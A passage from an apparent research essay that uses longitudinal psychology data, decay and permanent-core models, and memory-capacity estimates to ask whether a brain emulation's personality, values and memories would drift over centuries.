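Some of the changes in these studies may come from experiences that an emulation would not have. In a review that Damian and colleagues cite, people became more extraverted and less neurotic after entering a first romantic relationship, and more agreeable, conscientious and open when they moved from school to college or work. The effects are modest and the evidence is preliminary, and Wright and colleagues describe the average effects of life events as small and inconsistent. An emulation of a fifty-year-old would already have passed these milestones. We would have little reason to expect it to continue maturing unless its new life contained something comparable.

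Bodily ageing may explain part of the decline in extraversion. In the panels that Wright and colleagues analysed, health limitations rose by 1.99 SD between the ages of 15 and 90, and exercise frequency fell by 1.46 SD. People who tire easily or have trouble walking might well become less outgoing, and an emulation without an ageing body would avoid this. But parallel trends do not establish a cause, and old age also brings retirement and the deaths of friends. Harris and colleagues excluded three participants with dementia because brain degeneration can alter personality. An emulation would also avoid that degeneration.

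Social life can also help keep people the same. Damian and colleagues suggest that a class clown or class leader may still play that role at sixty, and that well-adjusted people choose surroundings that suit them and so feel less pressure to change. An emulation might lose this support on its first day if its operators chose its work and companions. The stability of middle-aged adults may therefore depend partly on marriages, careers and friendships that copying a brain would not reproduce. Studies of humans cannot show how much, because their participants kept at least some control over their surroundings and all grew older as they gained experience.

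## Values and moral views in studies that follow people for decades

Values influence what people choose when two things they care about conflict. A diligent, even-tempered accountant can still help a client hide money if she puts loyalty to the client above honesty towards the tax office, so anyone who trusts her with the books is relying on her values as well as her traits. Psychologists have followed adults' values for up to 26 years. Group averages shift slowly, by about 0.7 standard deviations at most. Individuals' answers fluctuate a good deal from one survey to the next, though much of that fluctuation seems to be temporary.

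### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz holds that people everywhere recognise the same ten basic values but rank them differently. Feygin and colleagues borrow his scheme for emulations. He arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Researchers often combine the ten values into four groups.

| Group | Values | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|
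| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | caring for other people and for nature |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | gaining status and success |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | keeping life safe and predictable |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | exploring, creating and taking risks |

Self-transcendence conflicts with self-enhancement, and conservation with openness to change.

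*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes Schwartz's two main questionnaires. In the older one, people rate 57 value terms from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In the newer one, they read descriptions of fictional characters, such as someone who wants others to recognise her achievements, and say how similar each character is to them. This version is easier for people who find abstract terms difficult.

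Some people rate every value highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings. Somebody who rates helpfulness 7 and social power 5, with an average of 6 across all values, scores +1 and −1. This correction matters because circumstances can move all the ratings together. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) found that people rated every value lower when unemployment was higher. After the correction, however, one value can rise only if another falls.

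Studies can also use the same name for a value but measure it with different items. The main Dutch panel uses an older questionnaire by Milton Rokeach, whose items researchers have to sort into Schwartz's categories. Smallenbroek and Stanciu count "social recognition" as achievement and "a world of beauty" as stimulation. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) uses the same panel but counts "social recognition" as power and "a world of beauty" as universalism. The two studies could therefore report different changes in a value even if their participants had given identical answers.

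### How far adults' values move

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and describe their value priorities as highly stable. The exception was conservation among women, which was most stable at age 50 and less stable afterwards. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, tested 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years. The correlation between tests averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 for people who retook a values questionnaire after six weeks, so much of the apparent change over four years may be measurement noise.

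The Dutch panel shows this more clearly because the same people answered seven surveys. Leijen and colleagues analysed 1,599 participants, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered every survey from 2008 to 2020. Across nine values, the average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. If the first year's figure reflected lasting change that continued at the same rate, the correlation after twelve years would be 0.53¹², which is practically zero. Most of the disagreement between two surveys must therefore come from noise or short-lived shifts. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 removes these and gives a rough estimate of 0.83 for the twelve-year correlation. By the formula used earlier for traits, a typical person would still end up about 0.56 standard deviations from their predicted position.

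The same researchers compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but a quarter of participants had correlations below 0.47, and one had almost exactly reversed their ranking. As with patterns of traits, part of the correlation arises because most people rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. Rankings were most stable among people born between 1946 and 1964, who were about 54 on average when the study began, and least stable among those born after 1979. The older group's stability is mildly reassuring for a project that scans people in middle age. However, the sample contains only 24 percent of the people who answered the values questions in 2008, and those who stay in a panel for twelve years may be unusually steady.

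Average scores also shift. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues analysed 7,833 people from the German general population between 1990 and 2016, as their average age rose from 21 to 45. Openness to change fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, and self-enhancement fell by 0.5 to 0.7, depending on education. Self-transcendence rose by 0.3 and conservation by about 0.6. But the conservation questions asked about having children and a happy relationship, so the increase may show only that people in their thirties have families and value them, not that they respect tradition or social order more.

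Their second sample, 242 German peace activists and sympathisers followed from about age 28 to 46, answered questions closer to Schwartz's own. Conservation rose here too, by about 0.4 standard deviations over 18 years. The participants' openness to change fell in their thirties and then returned to its starting level, so a ten-year study would have found only the decline.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu followed 10,860 Dutch adults for up to 11 years and found that benevolence and conformity tended to become more important to younger adults and less important to older ones, so we can't safely assume that people become kinder with age. Universalism rose at all ages, by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. If an emulation scanned at sixty kept changing as its human contemporaries do, it might come to care slightly more about humanity in general and slightly less about the people it knows.

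### Settled dispositions or lasting change

Change within individuals can be interpreted in more than one way in both German samples and the Dutch one. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues attribute about 45 percent of the variation in the peace activists' answers to change within the same person, and conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood. However, steady individual trends explain only 3 to 6 percent of the variation. The rest of the within-person variation could be noise, passing moods or lasting changes that do not follow a steady trend.

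In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020) devised a test to separate temporary changes in people's views from lasting ones by comparing two models. In the active updating model, people change their views in response to new information and keep the new views until something else changes them. In the settled dispositions model, people form a baseline early in life, and later departures from it are temporary.

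The test needs three surveys of the same people. Suppose Maria rates her support for a policy 5 in the first survey and 3 in the second, while Tom gives 3 and then 5. If people update their views, their second answers are the best guide to their third, so Tom should be more supportive than Maria in the third survey. If both are fluctuating around a settled baseline, the order of their first two answers does not matter, and we should expect the same third answer from each. With thousands of respondents, researchers can estimate how much better the second answer predicts the third than the first answer does.

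Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed panels of people three times each between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better. Most of the observed change was short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was more likely among younger people, and it was more likely in public behaviour and beliefs about prominent issues than in private attitudes.

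These panels each lasted only four years, so the test provides only limited evidence about long-running minds. A baseline that moved by 0.02 standard deviations a year would shift by 0.08 during a panel, too little to notice in most people, but by 0.8 over forty years. Lersch (2023) objects in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* that the case for stability relies on such short panels and conflicts with growing evidence from longer ones that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. He proposes a model in which early experience has lasting effects but adults can still adapt, and tests it on six long-running panels.

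It is also somewhat unclear what a settled disposition is. In his doctoral dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley asks whether people who return to a baseline hold a durable opinion or put together a new answer each time from stored considerations. The difference could matter for an emulation, because someone who improvises each answer from the same memories and surroundings will look consistent but might answer differently once the surroundings change.

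### Political and moral views

The longest-running evidence on political outlook comes from a group of Californians whom the psychologist Lewis Terman selected as gifted children. *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions* (Sears and Funk, 1999) traced their party loyalties and their position between liberal and conservative from 1940 to 1977. These leanings largely persisted from early adulthood to around retirement. Highly educated people like these tend to have more consistent political views than the general public, so most people's views may be less stable than this group's. The group may, however, be closer to the people a project would choose to emulate.

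Hatemi and Verhulst (2015), in *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, studied a broader group of 7,610 Australian twins and siblings with an average age of 33. About ten years later, 5,904 of them answered again. After allowing for measurement noise, Hatemi and Verhulst found a correlation between the two dates of 0.84 for religious attitudes and 0.82 for social attitudes, such as views on abortion and divorce. Personality traits in the same group had correlations of 0.73 to 0.80. In between, almost half the participants had married or divorced, had children, or changed their job or education. In a younger group, first tested at 16 to 19, the correlation for social attitudes was only 0.52, although the questions also differed between the two dates.

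Changes in traits explained little of the change in attitudes. Hatemi and Verhulst found that a rise of one standard deviation in a trait combining tough-mindedness with impulsiveness was associated with a shift of only about 0.07 standard deviations towards conservative views.

Students' moral decisions were less stable. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* (Bollich, Hill and colleagues, 2016) used records of men who attended Harvard in the 1960s. In their first and final years, the students considered 16 situations in which helping a friend meant breaking a rule. In one, they were supervising an exam and had to decide whether to report a friend for cheating. Their decisions correlated at 0.53 over the four years, compared with about 0.70 for agreeableness and conscientiousness. On average, they became more willing to help the friend, and this shift was largely unrelated to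 changes in their personalities.

Bollich and colleagues do not treat either choice as more moral. Some people would consider the shift towards loyalty an improvement, but a bank that had chosen one of these men for his strictness about rules probably would not. The bank could not have detected the shift from his conscientiousness scores, so an operator who monitored only an emulation's traits could miss a change in how it resolves such conflicts.

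### Conversion, migration and war

Schwartz expects adults' values to change mainly through upheavals in society, physical decline and life events such as parenthood or retirement. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer, 2019) reviewed 19 publications covering 25 adult samples. The review found that people mostly kept their positions relative to one another, with moderate to high correlations over time, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Average changes were small and seldom matched what theory or comparisons between age groups had predicted.

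Migration can change people's values temporarily. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo (2013), in *Rebound Effect in Personal Values*, followed people who moved from Russia to Finland. Some of their values changed after the move and later returned towards their original levels, as the settled dispositions model would predict. Schuster and colleagues cite a study of soldiers in the international force in Afghanistan, but a tour of duty lasts months and the soldiers then go home, whereas an emulation might have no earlier environment to return to.

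Religious conversion can have deeper effects. Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* and concluded that converts' basic traits change little, while their goals, attitudes and sense of who they are can change profoundly. Much of this evidence comes from converts' accounts of their own past, and converts have reasons to exaggerate how much they changed. Still, a convert's aims could change completely while their answers to a Big Five questionnaire stayed almost the same.

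People also choose many of these transitions. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues describe a study of English police trainees which suggests that people are more likely to strengthen values they already hold than to adopt opposing ones. For example, someone who joins the police because she values order will find that her colleagues value it too.

### Can people predict their own later values?

If a project asks its candidates what they expect to care about in the future, their answers will probably be unreliable even for a single decade. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than people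 ten years younger predicted for the same decade of life. A typical forty-year-old, for example, remembered changing more since thirty than a typical thirty-year-old expected to change by forty. The psychologists named this the end of history illusion because people seemed to think they had already become the person they would remain.

One objection is that people may exaggerate how different they used to be, in which case the predictions could be accurate. The psychologists checked this for personality by comparing the predictions with changes recorded in a separate American panel, and the predicted changes were too small. They had no similar record for checking predictions about values.

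Critics also point out that people can expect to change without knowing the direction. Suppose a woman thinks her concern for tradition is equally likely to rise or fall over ten years, typically by half a standard deviation. If a researcher asks her to fill in the questionnaire as her future self, her best guess is her present score, so she appears to predict no change. But if her uncertainty follows a bell curve, she expects to move by about 0.4 standard deviations in one direction or the other. A group of such people would appear to have the illusion even if each had judged the amount of change correctly.

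This objection weakens the claim that people are overconfident, but it doesn't make their forecasts more useful. If the woman were a candidate for emulation, her sincere statement that she would always respect tradition could reflect either an illusion or a best guess with a wide margin of error. Asking her how much her values might change, as well as what she expects them to be, would help distinguish the two.

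## Statistical models that extend human data to centuries

Anyone planning to run an emulation for centuries would need a forecast that covers far more time than any study of humans. Psychologists have formulas for how people's traits change over time, and these can be calculated for 1,000 years. Two of these formulas give almost the same results for the first twenty years but very different ones for the five-hundredth, so a long forecast depends more on the choice of formula than on the data.

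### Why a straight line fails

The simplest forecast multiplies a yearly rate of change by the number of years. In the panels that Wright and colleagues combined, average conscientiousness rose by 0.48 SD between the ages of 15 and 90, or 0.0064 SD a year. At that rate, it would rise by 6.4 SD over 1,000 years. On a questionnaire that runs from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.0 and an SD of 0.7, the average emulation would score about 7.5.

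Even the direction of change is uncertain. Schimmack (2019), in *Open SOEP No Significant Personality Change over 12 Years*, reports that average conscientiousness in the German panel was 0.26 SD lower in 2017 than in 2005. Linear extrapolation would give a fall of about 22 SD over 1,000 years. Schimmack suspects that repeated testing or events in those years caused the difference.

A straight-line extrapolation treats each year's change as a permanent addition and sets no limit to keep people within the human range. Psychologists instead use two formulas that describe how quickly a person's starting position relative to others stops predicting their later one. Because these formulas cover only relative position, they miss any change that all emulations share.

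### Steady decay

Suppose that each year people keep a fraction *r* of their distance from the average, while chance events add a small random shift. The correlation between one year's scores and the next year's is then *r*. Over two years it is *r* × *r*, and in general:

correlation after *t* years = *r*^*t*

With *r* = 0.985, the random shift is typically 0.17 SD a year, just enough to keep the population's spread constant.

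Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) explains how Heise used this rule in 1969 to separate real change from measurement noise. If a trait correlates 0.8 between the first and second tests and 0.5 between the second and third, it should correlate 0.4 between the first and third. Noise shrinks all three correlations by the same factor, which researchers can find by multiplying the two shorter-interval correlations and dividing by the correlation between the first and third tests.

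In 1984 Conley applied a model of steady decay to earlier studies and estimated a year-to-year correlation of 0.98 for personality traits and 0.99 for intelligence tests. Replication Index found a year-to-year correlation above 0.99 for personality in Midlife in the US, a panel tested three times over 20 years. In a comment under the article, Conley attributes the higher figure to the use of the same questionnaire each time.

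These small differences compound over long periods. The correlation halves every 34 years at 0.98 a year and every 69 years at 0.99. At the American panel's estimate for extraversion, 0.92 over 20 years, the correlation would fall to 0.12 after 500 years and 0.02 after 1,000.

At a correlation of zero, the source's score no longer helps predict the emulation's, and the two typically differ by 1.4 SD, as much as two strangers would. The emulation has not necessarily become monstrous, but a project that had carefully chosen an honest person as its source would be no better off than if it had picked someone at random.

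### A permanent core

*Patterns of Continuity* (Fraley and Roberts, 2005) combines three influences on personality in one model. Chance events, such as losing a job when a company shrinks, change people unpredictably. People also shape their surroundings, which then shape them, as when a sociable person chooses outgoing friends and becomes more certain of being sociable. Finally, a constant factor, such as a person's genes, affects them throughout life.

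In Fraley and Roberts's simulations, the correlation between early and later scores levelled off above zero when the constant was included, but decayed to zero when it was removed. The constant keeps pulling each person's score back towards its own fixed level, so chance events shift it only temporarily.

A simpler formula has the same feature. Each person's score consists of a permanent part and a changing part. If the permanent part accounts for a share *s* of the differences between people, and only the rest fades:

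correlation after *t* years = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*^*t*

Kenny and Zautra's 1995 trait-state model has a permanent part, a slowly changing part, and a third part for whatever affects a single test, including measurement error. *Matrix Decomposition-Based Approach to Estimate the STARTS Model* (2026) describes its use on 5,509 Australian school principals surveyed eight times about emotional exhaustion. The permanent and slowly changing parts contributed almost equally to the lasting differences between the principals.

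Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, pooled earlier studies using a model based on Kenny and Zautra's. After removing noise, they estimated that stable influences explain 83 percent of the differences in personality traits, but only 44 to 58 percent of the differences in life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood. Lucas and Donnellan (2007), in *How stable is happiness?*, found that about half of the lasting variation in life satisfaction never changes. In the German panel, Schimmack estimated a permanent share of 64 to 74 percent for the Big Five.

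Taken literally, these personality estimates mean that an emulation's traits would still correlate at 0.64 or more with its source's after a million years. But Fraley and Roberts point out that a constant in the environment produces the same predictions as a constant inside the person. If the constant lies in the marriages, careers and friendships that an emulation would leave behind, the correlation might decay to zero, even if the studies measured the constant correctly in humans.

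Part of the core may also be a habitual way of answering questionnaires. Schimmack estimated people's tendency to describe themselves favourably separately from the Big Five, and found that 64 percent of the differences between people in this tendency were also permanent. Researchers who did not separate the two would mistake some of this habit for stable personality.

### What decades of data can distinguish

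An illustrative comparison shows how long the two formulas give similar results. The steady-decay column uses *r* = 0.985, and the permanent-core column uses *s* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.974.

| Years | Steady decay | Permanent core |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

For a source whose agreeableness is 2 SD above average, the best prediction after 500 years is average agreeableness under steady decay. With the core, it is 0.8 SD above average, which is higher than about 79 percent of people.

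The gap is even wider for behaviour averaged over a whole career. *The Label Defines the Timescale* (2026) uses the permanent-core formula to calculate how well a single snapshot predicts a long-run average. Without a permanent part, the snapshot predicts the average less well as the period grows. Over 1,000 years, the figures behind the table imply a correlation between the source's score and the emulation's average of about 0.19 under steady decay and 0.63 with the core. The 0.63 is higher than the table's 0.40 because temporary fluctuations largely cancel out in an average.

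Human studies have difficulty detecting the early differences. For the 99 middle-aged men retested after thirty years, sampling error alone could move a correlation of about 0.65 by 0.11 in either direction, three times the gap between the columns. The columns differ more at fifty years, but Project Talent tested its participants only twice, and its estimate of 0.31 fits either formula. The correlation could still be falling toward zero, or it could have nearly reached a core of 0.30.

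A third test also fails to distinguish steady decay from a permanent core. In the American panel, neuroticism correlated at about 0.79 over ten years and 0.72 over twenty. If questionnaire noise multiplies every correlation by 0.87, steady decay reproduces both figures and predicts a correlation near zero after 1,000 years. If noise multiplies them by 0.90, a permanent core of 0.66 fits equally well, and the forecast for 1,000 years is 0.66. The forecast of whether any of the source's neuroticism survives therefore depends on a difference of 0.03 in the assumed effect of noise.

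Replication Index uses the panel to question the 2016 estimate of the core. In that model, the changing part of personality fades within a few years, so correlations over ten and twenty years should be equal. The twenty-year correlations were lower for all of the Big Five, which suggests the model overestimates the size of the core.

Fraley and Roberts drew on 3,218 correlations from 124 samples and fitted their model to the figures for neuroticism between ages 1 and 30. Correlations with scores at age 1 levelled off at about 0.2 to 0.3 instead of falling to zero. The model's typical error was 0.186 with the constant and 0.250 without it. This favours a core, but some improvement was likely anyway, because the constant gave the model an extra number to adjust. Long intervals were also scarce, and no study ran from age 8 to 30.

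More complicated models can fail altogether when there is too little data. Cole, Martin and Steiger (2005), in *Empirical and Conceptual Problems With Longitudinal Trait-State Models*, tested the trait-state approach on simulated data. With small samples or few rounds of testing, it tended to produce improper solutions, meaning impossible results such as a negative variance.

### Rare lasting breaks

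An emulation might also stay much the same for centuries and then change abruptly after a betrayal or an argument it could not answer. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) notes that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an artificial mind did the same, it would be hard to rule out new experiences shifting its values.

If the chance of a lasting break is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is:

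chance of a break = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

Suppose *p* is 0.1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of at least one break is then 1 percent over ten years, 5 percent over fifty, 39 percent over 500 and 63 percent over 1,000. The chance does not reach 100 percent after 1,000 years because some minds break more than once and 37 percent never break.

A correlation cannot distinguish these breaks from gradual drift. If each mind has a yearly chance *p* of a break, and a break leaves it with the trait score of a random stranger, the average correlation between sources and emulations after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*, the same formula as steady decay. A yearly chance of 1.5 percent gives 0.86 after ten years and 0.47 after fifty, matching the steady-decay column. But after ten years of gradual drift nearly everyone has changed somewhat, whereas with breaks 86 percent have not changed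 at all and 14 percent have become unrelated to their sources. An operator with a single emulation would therefore expect a moderate change under gradual drift, but a small chance of a complete change with breaks.

Rare breaks would be hard to detect with the ordinary test for reliable change. If researchers followed 1,000 people for ten years, a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a break would produce about ten breaks, while noise alone would push about fifty people past the test's threshold. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a break over 1,000 years is below 5 percent, they would need about 58,000 person-years without a break. That could be 5,800 people followed for ten years each, but only if the test had no false negatives or false positives.

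The formula also assumes that the yearly chance never changes. If it started at 0.1 percent and doubled every century because minds became more fragile with age, about 64 percent of minds would have broken after 300 years. If instead half of minds had a yearly chance of 0.2 percent and the other half were immune, the average would start at the same 0.1 percent, but only 43 percent of minds would have broken after 1,000 years. Researchers could hardly distinguish these cases with a fifty-year study.

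### States that a mind does not leave

Whether a changed mind can recover matters as much as how often it changes. Suppose a mind has a 0.1 percent chance each year of becoming deeply distrustful of everyone around it. If distrustful minds have a 5 percent chance each year of recovering, about 2 percent of minds are distrustful at any time in the long run. If they never recover, 63 percent are distrustful after 1,000 years, and eventually all of them are. After fifty years the difference is much smaller, with about 2 percent distrustful if recovery is possible and 5 percent if it isn't.

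Distrust could become what mathematicians call an absorbing state, one with no exit, because a distrustful mind avoids the people who might change its view. Fraley and Roberts give a human example of how this starts: someone who believes that others are untrustworthy seeks out untrustworthy partners, who confirm the belief. In their model this only slows the person's return, because the equations are linear and the pull of the constant grows in proportion to how far the person has moved from it. They suggest that future models should consider thresholds. Beyond a threshold, the pull could weaken or reverse, so a mind that had recovered from many small disappointments might not recover from a large one.

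A mind could also enter such a state on purpose. Forethought describes an extreme way for an institution to prevent value drift by forbidding any reasoning that could plausibly lead to it. An emulation that adopted this rule after its values had shifted would preserve the shift.

A permanent core gives little protection if absorbing states exist. With a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a break that erases all resemblance to the source, the permanent-core figure drops from 0.56 to 0.53 at fifty years and from 0.40 to 0.15 at 1,000 years. Psychologists could therefore measure the core accurately over human lifetimes and still badly overestimate how much of a person survives a millennium.

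### Data that would tell the models apart

Fraley and Roberts recommend at least three rounds of testing, and preferably many more, to separate steady decay from a permanent core. The longest intervals are the most informative if the participants were adults at the start and the sample is large. The 63-year Scottish study had a long enough interval but too few participants. Varying the questionnaire between tests would address Conley's worry about repetition.

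To detect sudden breaks, researchers need the whole distribution of individual changes. Gradual drift produces a bell curve, while breaks produce a cluster near zero and a few very large changes. Comparing people who kept their homes, jobs and companions with people who lost them all could show whether the stable core lies in people or in their surroundings.

They would also have to allow for age, because *r* is not constant in humans. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* followed 15,465 Australians and 21,777 Germans over four rounds of tests. In Australia, people's relative positions became more stable until about age 50 and less stable afterwards, while the German results were more mixed. Changes in health accounted for the later decline in stability, so a forecast for an emulation without an ageing body should probably leave that decline out.

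Emulations could supply much better data. At 1,000 times human speed, 200 subjective years take 73 days. If researchers ran emulations of 100 people for that long, the correlation between the emulations' traits and those of their sources would be about 0.05 under the steady-decay figures and 0.40 under the permanent-core ones, a gap too large to attribute to chance. If each emulation had a 0.1 percent chance of a break per year, about 18 of them would be affected. The sources would have to differ widely in character, because if all of them were equally honest, for example, researchers couldn't measure a correlation in honesty. The experiment would not detect processes that begin later, such as a mind running out of room for new memories in its sixth century.

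## Whether experience alone stiffens or overwrites a mind

As people grow old, their brain tissue deteriorates while their experience accumulates. Researchers have trouble separating the effects of the two in humans, but an emulation would separate them completely, because its simulated cells need not decay as its memories grew. If only failing tissue makes old people slower and less adaptable, an emulation could be as quick after 900 years as on its first day. If experience contributes too, the emulation would lose some adaptability however well its hardware worked. Experience probably makes unfamiliar material harder to learn, but it doesn't seem to explain all of human decline. Estimates of a brain's memory capacity are so uncertain that it might fill up within a few centuries or not for hundreds of thousands of years.

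### When abilities peak

Hartshorne and Germine (2015), in *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?*, analysed short online tests taken by 48,537 people, along with older data from standard intelligence and memory tests. They found no single age at which all cognitive abilities peak. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, where Hartshorne worked, processing speed peaks at 18 or 19. Short-term memory improves until about 25 and starts to drop around 35, while the ability to judge other people's emotions peaks in people's forties or fifties. Vocabulary peaked in people's late sixties or early seventies in the online data, but in their late forties in the older data.

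The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski combined such curves into one index covering intelligence, personality, financial literacy and moral reasoning. *Worried about turning 60?* (Gignac, 2025) reports that the index peaks between 55 and 60. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy* explains that the two psychologists weighted each trait by its importance for real-world functioning, so an index that gave more weight to speed would peak earlier.

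Both projects mainly compared people of different ages, so differences between generations could be mistaken for effects of aging. Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Age and cognitive skills* by using tests that 3,263 German adults took twice, 3.5 years apart. Average literacy rose until age 46 and then fell slightly, while numeracy rose until 41 and then fell more steeply. Workers who used these skills more than the median worker showed no average decline up to 65, the oldest age tested. Practice may have preserved their skills, but people may also read and calculate less once they start to find it difficult.

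Other abilities seem to fade earlier. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, which pooled data on 14,389 adults from three long-running studies, found that attention, language and other non-memory abilities began to decline in the early thirties, while memory began to decline only after 50.

None of these curves shows why an ability declines. A twenty-year-old whose processing speed has started to fall is also learning thousands of new words and faces, so either ageing tissue or growing knowledge could be the cause.

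### Knowledge as a cause of slowness

Michael Ramscar and colleagues argue in *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014) that older people do worse on many tests because they have more memories to search. The researchers trained computer models on growing amounts of material and found that the models' performance changed much as people's does with age. The Conversation's *The myth of age-related cognitive decline* describes one model that became slower at recognising words because it had learned more of them, not because the computer had aged.

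*The mismeasurement of mind*, a later paper by Ramscar, Sun and colleagues, applies the argument to a memory test in which people learn pairs of words. Some pairs make sense, such as "jury" and "duty", and others don't, such as "jury" and "eagle". Average recall falls from 78 percent for people in their twenties to 70 percent for people in their thirties, mostly because the pairs that don't make sense become harder.

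Their simulation uses a standard rule from research on animal learning. After each experience, the association between a cue and an outcome changes as follows:

change in association = learning rate × (what happened − what the model predicted)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the association between "jury" and "eagle" is 0.30. If "jury" appears without "eagle", the association changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.30) and falls to 0.27. After forty such experiences it is below 0.01. In the full simulation, "jury" also competed with "baby", which had often appeared with "eagle". The association between "jury" and "eagle" eventually became negative, so the model would have had to unlearn it before learning the pair, even though its learning rule still worked as well as it had at the start.

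Ramscar and colleagues tested the idea on people by comparing native German speakers aged 38 to 53 with Chinese speakers of the same age who had learned German later. The Chinese speakers remembered more German word pairs, despite having less experience of the language. But each group had only 20 people, and the native speakers did better on the hardest pairs, which their experience should have made especially hard for them. The researchers suggest that the Chinese speakers had tried to use Chinese to link those words.

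Shafto, James and colleagues (2016), in *Age-Related Increases in Verbal Knowledge Are Not Associated With Word Finding Problems*, looked for the same effect in tip-of-the-tongue failures, when people know a name but can't quite recall it. They showed 708 British adults the faces of 50 famous people. Those who knew more words had fewer of these failures, whereas they should have had more if a crowded memory were the cause. This benefit of knowledge shrank with age and disappeared at about 69. Taking knowledge into account also made the effect of age look larger. Shafto and colleagues point out that most of the 2014 simulations concerned recognising words, whereas tip-of-the-tongue failures are failures to produce them.

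Older people can also answer slowly for reasons other than memory and thought. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) lists poorer eyesight, slower movement and greater caution. An emulation could avoid the first two, since engineers would supply its senses and any body it had.

Aging brain tissue probably still contributes to cognitive decline. *Detection of Age-Related Cognitive Decline Over Short Time Frames* reports that healthy older adults' peak performance on a learning task fell by about 2 percent a year, and faster at higher ages. If accumulated knowledge alone caused the decline, it would more likely slow with age, because each extra year adds proportionally less to a lifetime's experience.

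The word-pair experiments suggest that even a very old emulation should easily learn whatever fits its experience but have trouble with whatever contradicts it. Ramscar and colleagues cite a study in which older adults remembered realistic grocery prices better than unrealistic ones. An emulated shopkeeper who had seen 400 years of stable prices might learn a normal price at once but need many reminders of the new prices after sudden inflation.

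### Room for a thousand years of memories

Accumulated experience could also fill the brain. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much information an adult retains. He used experiments that tested people's memory of text, pictures or music minutes or days later. Many of these experiments corrected for guessing by comparing participants' scores with those of people who had never seen the material (Merkle 1988, *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*). People remembered about two bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) for each second they spent memorising, whatever the material. Over a lifetime this comes to somewhat more than a billion (10⁹) bits, though Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

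Landauer estimated the memory of a single picture at 10 to 14 bits, and later experiments fit this range reasonably well. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, report that newer studies imply 13.8 bits for adults and 10.4 for young children.

At two bits a second for sixteen waking hours a day, a person would store about 42 million bits a year. A thousand years would require 42 billion bits, or about five gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The computer would therefore have plenty of storage, but a faithful emulation keeps its memories in simulated synapses, and the model has a limited number of these. Engineers could add more, but that would alter the brain they had set out to copy.

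Mollica and Piantadosi cite an upper limit of 10¹³ bits, based on the number of synapses in the cortex. Merkle warns against treating such figures as usable capacity, because the brain is highly redundant and many synapses may not contribute to memory. The following table shows how much the assumed capacity matters. Its last column assumes that each new bit replaces a randomly chosen old one, so the share of the source's memories left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the number of years needed to fill the brain.

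| Synaptic bits used per remembered bit | Bits a brain can remember | Years to fill it | Source's memories left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹³ | 240,000 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 10¹¹ | 2,400 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 240 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 10⁹ | 24 | practically none |

No measurement has shown which row is right. The last row uses Landauer's lifetime total as a ceiling, which he did not intend. He titled his reply to a critic *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (Landauer, 1988). If the third row is right, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would take about three calendar months to fill an empty brain.

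Recall could become less flexible before the brain is full. Landauer speculated in 1986 that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than their memories need. If a brain can hold 10¹³ bits, a fifty-year-old has about 4,800 times the capacity needed, and after another thousand years would have about 230 times. That may still be ample, but nobody knows what ratio flexible recall requires.

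### Forgetting the reasons for a commitment

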